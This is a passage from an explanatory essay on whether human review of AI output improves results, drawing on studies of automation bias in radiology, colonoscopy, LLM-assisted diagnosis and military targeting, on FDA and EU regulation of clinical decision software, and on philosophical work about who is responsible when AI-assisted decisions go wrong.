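The physician still reviews the software's result and advises the patient about a referral, but does not have to examine the photographs. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that "autonomous" has this limited meaning, and that the software screens patients for referral but does not give a final diagnosis. IDx-DR is no longer the only such test. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, evaluated a competitor, AEYE-DS, in three studies with more than 1,200 patients.

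### Why testing can replace a reviewer

The primary care doctor, the obvious person to review IDx-DR's result, may be worse than the software at detecting disease. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly caught only 33, 34 or 73 per cent of cases by the same grading standard. At 73 per cent, they would have found about 145 of the trial's 198 patients with disease, compared with the software's 173. The comparison is rough because the studies involved different patients, but it gives little reason to let a non-specialist overrule the software.

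IDx-DR's task also suits testing, because the device answers one yes-or-no question and expert readers can establish the right answer independently. But two patients with kidney failure and identical test results may reasonably want different treatments. A trial cannot establish one correct answer for both, so a clinician who knows the patient can still contribute to the decision.

The consequences of a mistake matter too. The FDA reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so later screenings can catch a case the software missed. A false alarm leads to an eye examination, which the patient should have every year anyway. Missed sepsis could kill a patient within days, so the same error rate would be much harder to accept.

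People still check some results, but only after the software has sorted the patients. Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them have the disease. At the adjusted rates from the trial, the software would refer 87 of the 100 and about 84 of the other 900. An eye specialist would then examine all 171 and could correct the false alarms. The software would tell the other 829 to come back in a year, including 13 who have the disease. Nobody is likely to notice those 13 mistakes before the next screening unless the patients have a separate eye examination.

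Removing the clinician can also help more people get tested. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial in which an autonomous system raised the screening completion rate among young people with diabetes to 100 per cent. But the paper also notes that removing the clinician means losing the continual feedback they would provide. If the software began to perform worse on a new group of patients, there would be no clinician reading the images who could notice.

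The argument for replacing review with testing depends on good tests, and few devices have evidence like that for IDx-DR. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for studies of every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The 2018 trial of IDx-DR measured only how well the software detected disease, not whether patients kept their sight.

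### Human factors testing

Even an autonomous device depends on the people who operate it, so human factors testing checks whether the intended users can use it correctly in realistic conditions. For IDx-DR, the critical task was taking four photographs of sufficient quality. IDx wanted newly trained staff to manage this for at least 80 per cent of patients, and in the trial they did so for 96 per cent. The Code of Federal Regulations requires both operator training and human factors testing for this type of device.

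When software advises a clinician, the clinician's critical task is to notice when a recommendation is wrong. A developer could test this by giving doctors realistic cases with a few planted errors and counting how many errors they catch. The January guidance says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. But an official said at the March briefing that the FDA has no specific recommendations on what testing would show this, although it may ask for such evidence if it has doubts.

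The FDA required evidence that clinic staff could photograph an eye, but it does not routinely require evidence that doctors can recognise when advice from exempt software is bad.

### What European law adds

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has no similar exemption for advice that a clinician can check. Software with a medical purpose is generally a device, and how strict the rules are depends largely on the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally falls into class IIa, for which an independent body must assess the manufacturer's compliance. It rises to class IIb if those decisions could lead to a serious deterioration in health or to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

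The kidney tool would therefore probably be a device in Europe. In *Snitem* (2017), decided under the previous EU rules, the Court of Justice held that software is a device if it uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses. The FDA, by contrast, lists drug interaction alerts among the software that can fall outside device regulation.

European law also requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use, taking into account users' training and working environment. Making a device usable is therefore a legal duty, and it does not exempt the manufacturer from regulation. The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

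### Being able to review and actually reviewing

The fourth criterion concerns what the software enables a clinician to do, so meeting it does not prove that clinicians review the recommendations. A doctor with ten minutes for each patient may never open the page that explains a recommendation. The kidney tool could remain exempt even if every doctor who used it accepted the first option on the list.

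The medical blog DocNotes (2026) supports the principle that clinicians should understand why software makes a recommendation, but warns that the quality of explanations will vary and that "automation bias is real". The FDA says that urgency makes this bias worse, which implies that some of it remains even when clinicians have plenty of time. Experiments on clinicians who use AI can help measure how much remains, but the exemption does not depend on their results.

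There is still a good case for light regulation. Doctors looked up treatments in guidelines long before software helped them. They could misread a guideline or follow it without thinking, but the FDA did not regulate textbooks as devices. Software that finds the right passage and compares it with the patient's record does much the same job faster, and its user is a licensed professional who may know things that aren't in the record. Device regulation would add costs and delays, and could discourage developers from updating their products when medical advice changes. Judging by Lunde's figures, it would not guarantee good evidence either.

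This case is strongest for something like a drug interaction alert, which a doctor can quickly confirm from a source she trusts. It is weaker for another of the FDA's examples, a ranked list of cancer drugs based on a database of clinical studies. The FDA would accept that the list meets the fourth criterion if the software explains the ranking, identifies the full study reports and briefly summarises the strength of each. A doctor could then review the ranking independently, but a busy one is unlikely to read many of the reports.

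The FDA once considered risk more directly. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) explained that an earlier policy spared some low-risk software for non-serious conditions from regulation, even if the professional could not independently evaluate its recommendations. The 2022 guidance made the limits of that policy much less clear. A rule based on risk would allow some software that doesn't explain its recommendations, but regulators would not have to assume that doctors read explanations.

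Politicians have mostly pressed for less regulation. Senator Bill Cassidy complained in 2024 that the 2022 guidance departed from the Cures Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the new version would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Medmarc, an insurer, thinks it significantly relaxes the rules, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that it is not a fundamental shift, because many existing policies remain. The FDA did not ask for public comments before issuing the new version, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider unusual for changes of this size.

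### Generative AI

According to the FDA, software that uses a large language model can meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations. Whether it does so may be difficult to judge, because a language model can write a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. A doctor can still check that the guideline it cites exists and applies to her patient, but she will find it harder to discover what the model left out.

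In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess the risks of generative AI devices, evaluate the devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that further guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

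*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that organisations representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because they believe developers are best equipped to evaluate the technology. Their argument concerns regulated devices, but it also raises doubts about exempting advisory software on the grounds that doctors can check its advice. If doctors are poorly placed to evaluate a regulated generative AI device, they may also struggle to evaluate a similar model that is exempt.

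## Does checking by a person make the results better?

Exempting advisory software on the grounds that a doctor can check it makes sense only if doctors catch its mistakes. Much of the case for human judgement over weapons likewise depends on commanders catching mistakes. If reviewers miss most errors, or add more than they remove, a rule meant to prevent errors causes delay and false reassurance instead. Copyright doesn't depend on whether human involvement improves the result, since a person can be the author of a bad picture.

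### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an AI system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and a person reviews every output. She catches a share *c* of the errors and puts them right, but she also wrongly overrides a share *w* of the correct outputs. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

0.05*c* > 0.95*w*

If 95 per cent of the outputs are correct, a reviewer has nineteen chances to spoil a correct output for every chance to fix a wrong one. Her checking improves the results only if the share of correct outputs she spoils is less than one-nineteenth of the share of errors she catches. If she catches 60 per cent of the errors, she must spoil less than about 3 per cent of the correct outputs.

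The table compares two reviewers who each check 1,000 cases and catch 60 per cent of the errors. They differ only in how often they override a correct output.

| | Overrides 2% of correct outputs | Overrides 4% of correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 50 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 30 | 30 |
| New errors added | 19 | 38 |
| Errors after review | 39 | 58 |

The reviewer who overrides 4 per cent of correct answers would still be useful if the AI were wrong in 20 per cent of cases. In 1,000 cases, she would catch 120 of its 200 errors and add 32, leaving 112. But she can make a more accurate system's results worse, so a review requirement may stop helping after a company updates its software.

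The calculation counts all mistakes equally, but some are usually worse than others. If the reviewer catches 30 missed tumours and orders 38 unnecessary scans, most patients would think the review worthwhile.

It also treats *c* as fixed, although people check less carefully when a system is usually right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to catch, and it may also make reviewers worse at catching them.

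### When the advice is wrong

Reviewers can do badly on both *c* and *w*. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

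| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists caught 45.5 per cent of the errors but disagreed with 17.7 per cent of the correct suggestions. Since 70 per cent of the suggestions were right, they gave the correct rating about 71 per cent of the time (0.7 × 82.3 + 0.3 × 45.5), only slightly more often than if they had accepted every suggestion. The inexperienced group was right only about 62 per cent of the time. If the suggestions were wrong 5 per cent of the time and the very experienced radiologists behaved the same way, they would be right in about 80 per cent of cases, compared with 95 per cent for the AI alone.

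The problem is probably smaller in a real clinic than in this study. Sánchez points out that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than the one tested, and that the radiologists' ratings affected no patients. A rating one step off on the scale may also not change a woman's treatment.

Doctors who use chatbots can make the same kind of mistake. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician.

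The researchers gave half the doctors AI suggestions with planted errors in three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for those who received unaltered suggestions. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Because all the doctors had taken the course and could consult the AI, the trial doesn't show whether the training helped or whether flawed advice was worse than none.

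*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI that made suggestions while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient, and it too found signs of overreliance. Human advice can cause the same problem. Sánchez describes another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

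Missing advice can mislead people too. In a small study that Sánchez cites, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent when they worked alone and 39 per cent with the AI. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may not be as large in ordinary screening. But the result suggests that readers take the absence of a prompt as a sign that nothing is wrong.

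Evidence from real consultations is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't, and found no systematic difference. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it doesn't show how often the doctors would have caught a wrong assessment.

### A trial that changed the radiologists' task

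The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

In the control group, two radiologists read every examination, which is standard practice. In the other group, software first scored each examination for risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that examinations with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores went to two. The software also helped the radiologists detect possible cancers. At least one radiologist therefore still read every examination, but the software's score determined whether a second one did.

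| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44 per cent. The last row of the table matters because finding more cancers at screening would be less reassuring if more also appeared afterwards. The trial showed that the AI-supported method was not substantially worse on this measure, but did not show that it was better, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.65 to 1.18.

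A Danish study helps explain why the method worked. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* found that the first reader detected 63.7 per cent of cancers, while two readers, with a further opinion when they disagreed, detected 73.9 per cent with almost the same specificity. But most second readings are of healthy women. The Swedish software directed second readings to the women most likely to have cancer.

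MASAI did not test the software without radiologists, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists added. It also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the additional cancers found would never have caused harm.

### Are teams better than the AI alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. MIT Sloan (2024) reports that teams often fell short in making decisions but showed promise in creative work. They were also more likely to succeed at tasks where people outperformed the AI.

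This fits the arithmetic. Someone who is better than the AI at a task can often recognise its errors, so her *c* is high and her *w* is low. Someone who is worse than the AI has little basis for deciding when to disagree with it, and most of her corrections may be mistakes.

A human-AI team can do worse than the better of the two would alone and still do better than the person alone. The result of MASAI, the Swedish trial, is therefore compatible with the findings of Vaccaro and colleagues, because the trial compared AI-supported radiologists with unsupported ones. But a rule that a person must review an AI's output should be judged by comparing the team with the AI alone.

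Later medical research has mostly agreed with the 2024 analysis on that comparison. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than medical AI alone. It also reports that people tend to override algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate, and that highly trained experts do so most.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), one of the best-known trials, tested fifty doctors on difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, but GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. In a later trial, GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance, and other work suggests larger gains when doctors receive training or follow a structured way of working with the AI.

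Sánchez suggests that the difference between screening and diagnosis comes from how hard the output is to check. A radiologist needs only a few seconds to look at a spot that software has marked, but a doctor checking a proposed diagnosis has to do much of the reasoning needed to reach one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would account for why a very capable model added so little.

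### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer needs skill at the task to recognise an error, and regular use of AI may weaken that skill. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can highlight possible growths during the examination, and in many trials this has helped doctors find more adenomas.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how experienced doctors performed when they went back to working without AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises their results from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 patients they examined. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients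 they examined without AI. One of the researchers told Fortune (2025) that he thought overreliance on AI was partly responsible for the drop.

The fall is worrying but might have other causes. Zhou notes that the patients differed between the two periods, and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. Detection of advanced adenomas barely changed. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss of skill lasts.

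*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a Japanese study that followed doctors for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies, found no such decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas became better at working without AI, while weaker doctors neither improved nor got worse. The study took place at a single centre, and some of its researchers had helped develop the AI.

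*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations without AI. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. The study did not assign patients at random, however, so the groups may have differed in ways that the matching did not account for.

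People can also learn an AI's mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which participants who had worked with a biased system kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. If this happens to reviewers, even those who form their own opinion first may start to make the same mistakes as the system.

### Decisions about whom to attack

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how willing people were to follow bad advice in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight pictures in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

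In the first experiment, 135 people reversed their identification in 58 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed with them, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent. In the second, 423 people reversed theirs in 67 per cent of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong, and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

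Kahn and colleagues found much less deference among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had up to ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, sometimes from an AI, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

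When the AI's advice was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it in about 8 per cent of cases and the public in 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The cadets also changed their answers more often when they heard that their adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it was still in testing (4.6 per cent). Military training may explain the results, but the study can't separate it from the cadets' other advantages, such as knowing more about AI.

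Even the public deferred far less in the aircraft task than participants did in the drone experiments. The comparison is rough, but one notable difference is that people could check what they saw against a guide in the easier aircraft rounds, whereas in the drone task the symbol had disappeared and they had to rely on memory.

The cadets' tendency to reject good advice is harder to measure. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets refused correct advice in 44 per cent of trials, about the same rate as the public. That figure covers 516 trials, nearly all of the roughly 524 easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). It therefore appears to include rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet and there was nothing to refuse.

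### What makes a reviewer useful

Reviewers do better when they have evidence that doesn't come from the AI. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it could not influence their first opinions. The AI acted as a third reader, and if any of the three flagged a mammogram, the radiologists discussed it. This worked better than conventional reading.

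An AI's explanation is a poor substitute for independent evidence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices became less accurate when they received wrong recommendations with simple explanations.

Reviewers need time, but time alone is not enough. Participants in the drone experiments could take as long as they liked and still deferred to a robot whose advice was random. They had also given their own answer first, which is a common proposal for keeping reviewers independent. Another proposal is to offer advice only on request, but the doctors in Pakistan could choose whether to consult the AI, and its errors still misled them. In a meal-planning experiment that Holbrook and colleagues cite, measures that made people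 think more analytically did reduce overtrust.

Feedback lets reviewers learn when to trust a system if it covers enough cases. The drone participants never found out whether the robot was right, while ten good suggestions made the radiologists too confident in the eleventh. A doctor who sees one alert at a time may not notice that a system is failing. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before researchers tested it independently on 38,455 hospital stays. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. Somebody has to collect the results from many patients and report them to the people who rely on the system.

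Reviewers also need the authority to disagree. Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into categories of support. The rules allowed advisers to override it, but the EDPS report says that some managers discouraged or prohibited this. An adviser who isn't allowed to correct any errors has a *c* of zero, even if they spot every one.

Sending reviewers only the doubtful cases can help more than asking them to check every case carefully. The reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors and overrides 4 per cent of correct outputs raised the number of errors from 50 to 58 when she reviewed all 1,000 cases. If the system can pick out 200 doubtful cases that contain 40 of the 50 errors, and she reviews only those, she catches 24 errors and adds about six, which leaves 32. But nobody looks for the ten errors in the other 800 cases. The Swedish trial reduced this risk by having at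 least one radiologist read every case.

### From clinics to battlefields

Soldiers probably share doctors' tendency to accept advice they cannot check, but medical studies don't show how often soldiers do this. Kahn and colleagues describe their experiment as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Its participants were students identifying aircraft on a screen, and they were neither sleep-deprived nor under fire, as soldiers in combat may be.

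Evidence from real conflicts consists mostly of individual cases and disputed reports. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. They also think early reports were probably wrong to say that operators of Israel's Lavender system had only seconds to assess each target. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, more careful operators might have made little difference, because the commanders had already decided how much error to tolerate.

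Medical reviewers can also learn from their mistakes more easily than military reviewers can. Two years of follow-up or a biopsy usually shows whether a radiologist was right. After an air strike, the attackers may never reach the site to find out whom they killed. An enemy can use decoys to fool the software, so its error rate may be far higher in war than in peacetime tests.

Some mistakes are also worse than others, which can justify a reviewer who makes the system less accurate overall. Suppose software proposes 1,000 strikes, 50 of which would wrongly hit civilians, and an officer can veto strikes but not add them. She vetoes 20 per cent of the wrong strikes and 4 per cent of the lawful ones, so she stops 10 strikes on civilians and 38 lawful strikes. Total errors rise from 50 to 68, but many people would give up almost four lawful strikes to prevent one on civilians. The same reviewer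 would be too dangerous for a ship under missile attack, because wrongly vetoing a single interception might sink the ship.

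## Can the person in charge fairly be held responsible?

A law can require a person to be in charge even if she does not improve the results. When a patient dies or a missile hits a bus, families and courts need someone who can explain the decision. The UN weapons draft separately obliges states to ensure individual accountability.

Being responsible can mean having to explain what happened, deserving blame or having to pay. These don't always fall on the same person. A surgeon who makes an honest mistake may owe her patient an explanation while the hospital's insurer pays, and perhaps nobody thinks she deserves punishment. Blame is the hardest of the three to assign fairly when a machine did part of the work.

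### The responsibility gap

People usually blame someone only if she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine can learn, there may be nobody who meets both conditions. With an ordinary product, responsibility depends on whether the product works as its instructions describe. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down his house is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning after its sale changes the rules by which it acts, so the operator can no longer rely on the instructions to know what to expect, and the manufacturer can't predict its behaviour either.

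One of his examples is a Mars vehicle that learns from video images which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't command it to go there. The programmer chose a suitable learning method and implemented it correctly, but the vehicle picked its path using what it had learned on Mars.

One remedy is to have an expert check every output. Matthias rejected this for software that diagnoses lung cancer, because the software was meant for places without an experienced pathologist. He wrote that if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. His claim is too broad, because software can also help experts who are present, as it did in the Swedish breast screening trial. But it is a fair objection to requiring a specialist to check the results of a test like IDx-DR, which exists partly because too few patients see a specialist.

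The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots*. He holds that respect for an enemy requires that someone can be held responsible for killing him. Suppose an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned the military that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they cannot predict everything a learning system will do. The commander accepted a risk by sending it, as she would with artillery, but Sparrow thinks blaming her becomes less fair the more the aircraft chooses its own targets. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. He concludes that using such weapons is wrong if nobody can be held responsible.

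Sparrow expects that human approval of each strike will solve this problem only temporarily, because faster combat and vulnerable radio links will push armed forces to stop requiring it. Even now, approval may not fully solve the problem. A pilot who makes the final decision may rely on a computer to identify hostile aircraft, and if it misidentifies one, it is unclear how far she is to blame.

### Answering for the decision to deploy

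The main reply to Sparrow is that people chose to use the weapon. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier. The child may not be fully responsible for a killing, but the adults who armed him and sent him to fight certainly are. Himmelreich (2019) likewise rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm. *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (Wood, 2024) adds that in almost all cases some human will obviously be responsible for deciding to deploy the weapon and for the consequences.

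This reply works well if the commander knew, or should have known, that the weapon wasn't good enough. It is less satisfying if a thoroughly tested weapon fails in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Simpson and Müller discuss a similar problem with bridges. An engineer designs a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather, an official inspects it, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If it collapses under conditions it should have withstood, at least one of them is responsible. If it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is, because a stronger bridge would have been a poor use of money.

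Simpson and Müller therefore accept that nobody will be to blame for some deaths, but they deny that this makes autonomous weapons impermissible. They think the important question is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly. That is a reasonable test for a bridge, whose users share the benefits. But civilians near a battlefield may bear the risk of an autonomous weapon without gaining anything from it, so the comparison with a bridge does not settle how reliable the weapon must be.

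A person can also owe an answer without being at fault. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) gives the example of a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over and kills a child. It would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. In Kiener's view, anyone who causes a harm that she had a duty to guard against must answer for it in this way.

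If the lorry drives itself, its software engineers, testers, safety officials and users may all have to answer for any harm it causes. Kiener concludes that AI creates too many responsible people rather than too few. He acknowledges that most philosophers don't recognise responsibility without fault as genuine moral responsibility. But his account gives lawmakers a good reason to name someone in advance, since a grieving family may get no answer if everyone involved refers them to someone else. The named person can owe the family an explanation without deserving blame.

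### The moral crumple zone

People often blame the nearest human, whether or not that is fair. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The operator absorbs the blame, but this protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measured the plane's airspeed. The autopilot could not work without reliable readings, so the pilots had to take over without the automatic protection that normally prevents a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it.

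The plane's design made the mistake harder to correct. At one point, one pilot was pushing his control stick forward while the other pulled back, and neither could feel what the other was doing. The nose rose so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped warning of a stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

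Elish accepts that the pilots had enough time and should have had enough knowledge to recover. But both junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus planes, where pilots mainly monitor the automation. Airbus also knew that the tubes could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane. The official French report covered the crew's actions, their training and the feedback from the plane's systems, but American news stories focused on the pilots.

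Autopilot certification rules encourage people to blame the pilot when a handover goes wrong. Under these rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gave the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so only the pilot can officially have failed, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly.

Not every accident produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. Its display led technicians to believe it had not delivered a dose, so they repeated the treatment. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are probably at greater risk of blame after a sudden disaster, when reporters can see what the operators did before they know why.

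Elish studied public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, but companies can have an interest in both. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein argues that organisations use human oversight partly to manage who bears liability.

### When a radiologist disagrees with AI

Jurors may also judge people more harshly because of what a machine did. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about two radiologists who were being sued, one for missing a brain bleed and the other for missing a chest abnormality in a patient who later died.

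The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One left out AI entirely. In the others, the AI had either found or missed the abnormality, and participants either did or did not learn its error rate. These are the reported results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | Just over 56% |
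| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its negative results were wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but was about a third more likely to lose the lawsuit when the AI had given a correct warning than when no AI was used. Disclosing the AI's error rates helped the radiologist in these cases too, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* Michael Bernstein, the lead author, thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right and become more sympathetic to the radiologist once they learn that it isn't.

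The radiologist's way of working also matters. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up study with 282 participants, varied how often the radiologist had read the scan. About 75 per cent sided against a radiologist who had read it once, compared with 53 per cent against one who had read it twice, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. AJMC (2026) cautions that the study cannot predict the outcome of real cases, and that nobody knows whether a second reading would help if the AI had also missed the abnormality.

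These experiments cover only cases where the radiologist was wrong. A radiologist is unlikely to be sued for correctly dismissing a false alarm, or for ordering an unnecessary scan to be safe. If she worries about being sued, her safest course is to follow up every warning. But then she no longer corrects the AI's false alarms, which is one of the reasons for having her there.

### Deferring to the AI or overriding it

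Courts tend to favour standard care, so some legal scholars feared that liability would push doctors to reject unusual treatments recommended by AI, even when they were better for the patient. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on independent medical experts.

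Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommended chemotherapy dose. They rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings from the newer study.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US public | German doctors | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
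| Standard | Nonstandard dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Americans rated doctors 0.42 points higher for agreeing with the AI, whichever dose they gave, but only 0.29 points higher for choosing the standard dose. A doctor who rejected an AI's advice to give the standard dose therefore received neither increase. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, doctors who accepted its advice and those who rejected it received statistically equivalent ratings in all three groups.

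The results give doctors seeking legal protection little reason to override unusual advice, but a clear reason to accept standard advice. Accepting standard advice is usually harmless because standard care suits most patients, but it could hurt a patient whose doctor knows something that isn't in the medical record. The study used one cancer case and a tool that the hospital used routinely, so the results may not apply to judgments about an unfamiliar chatbot.

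### Three ways to combine a person and a machine

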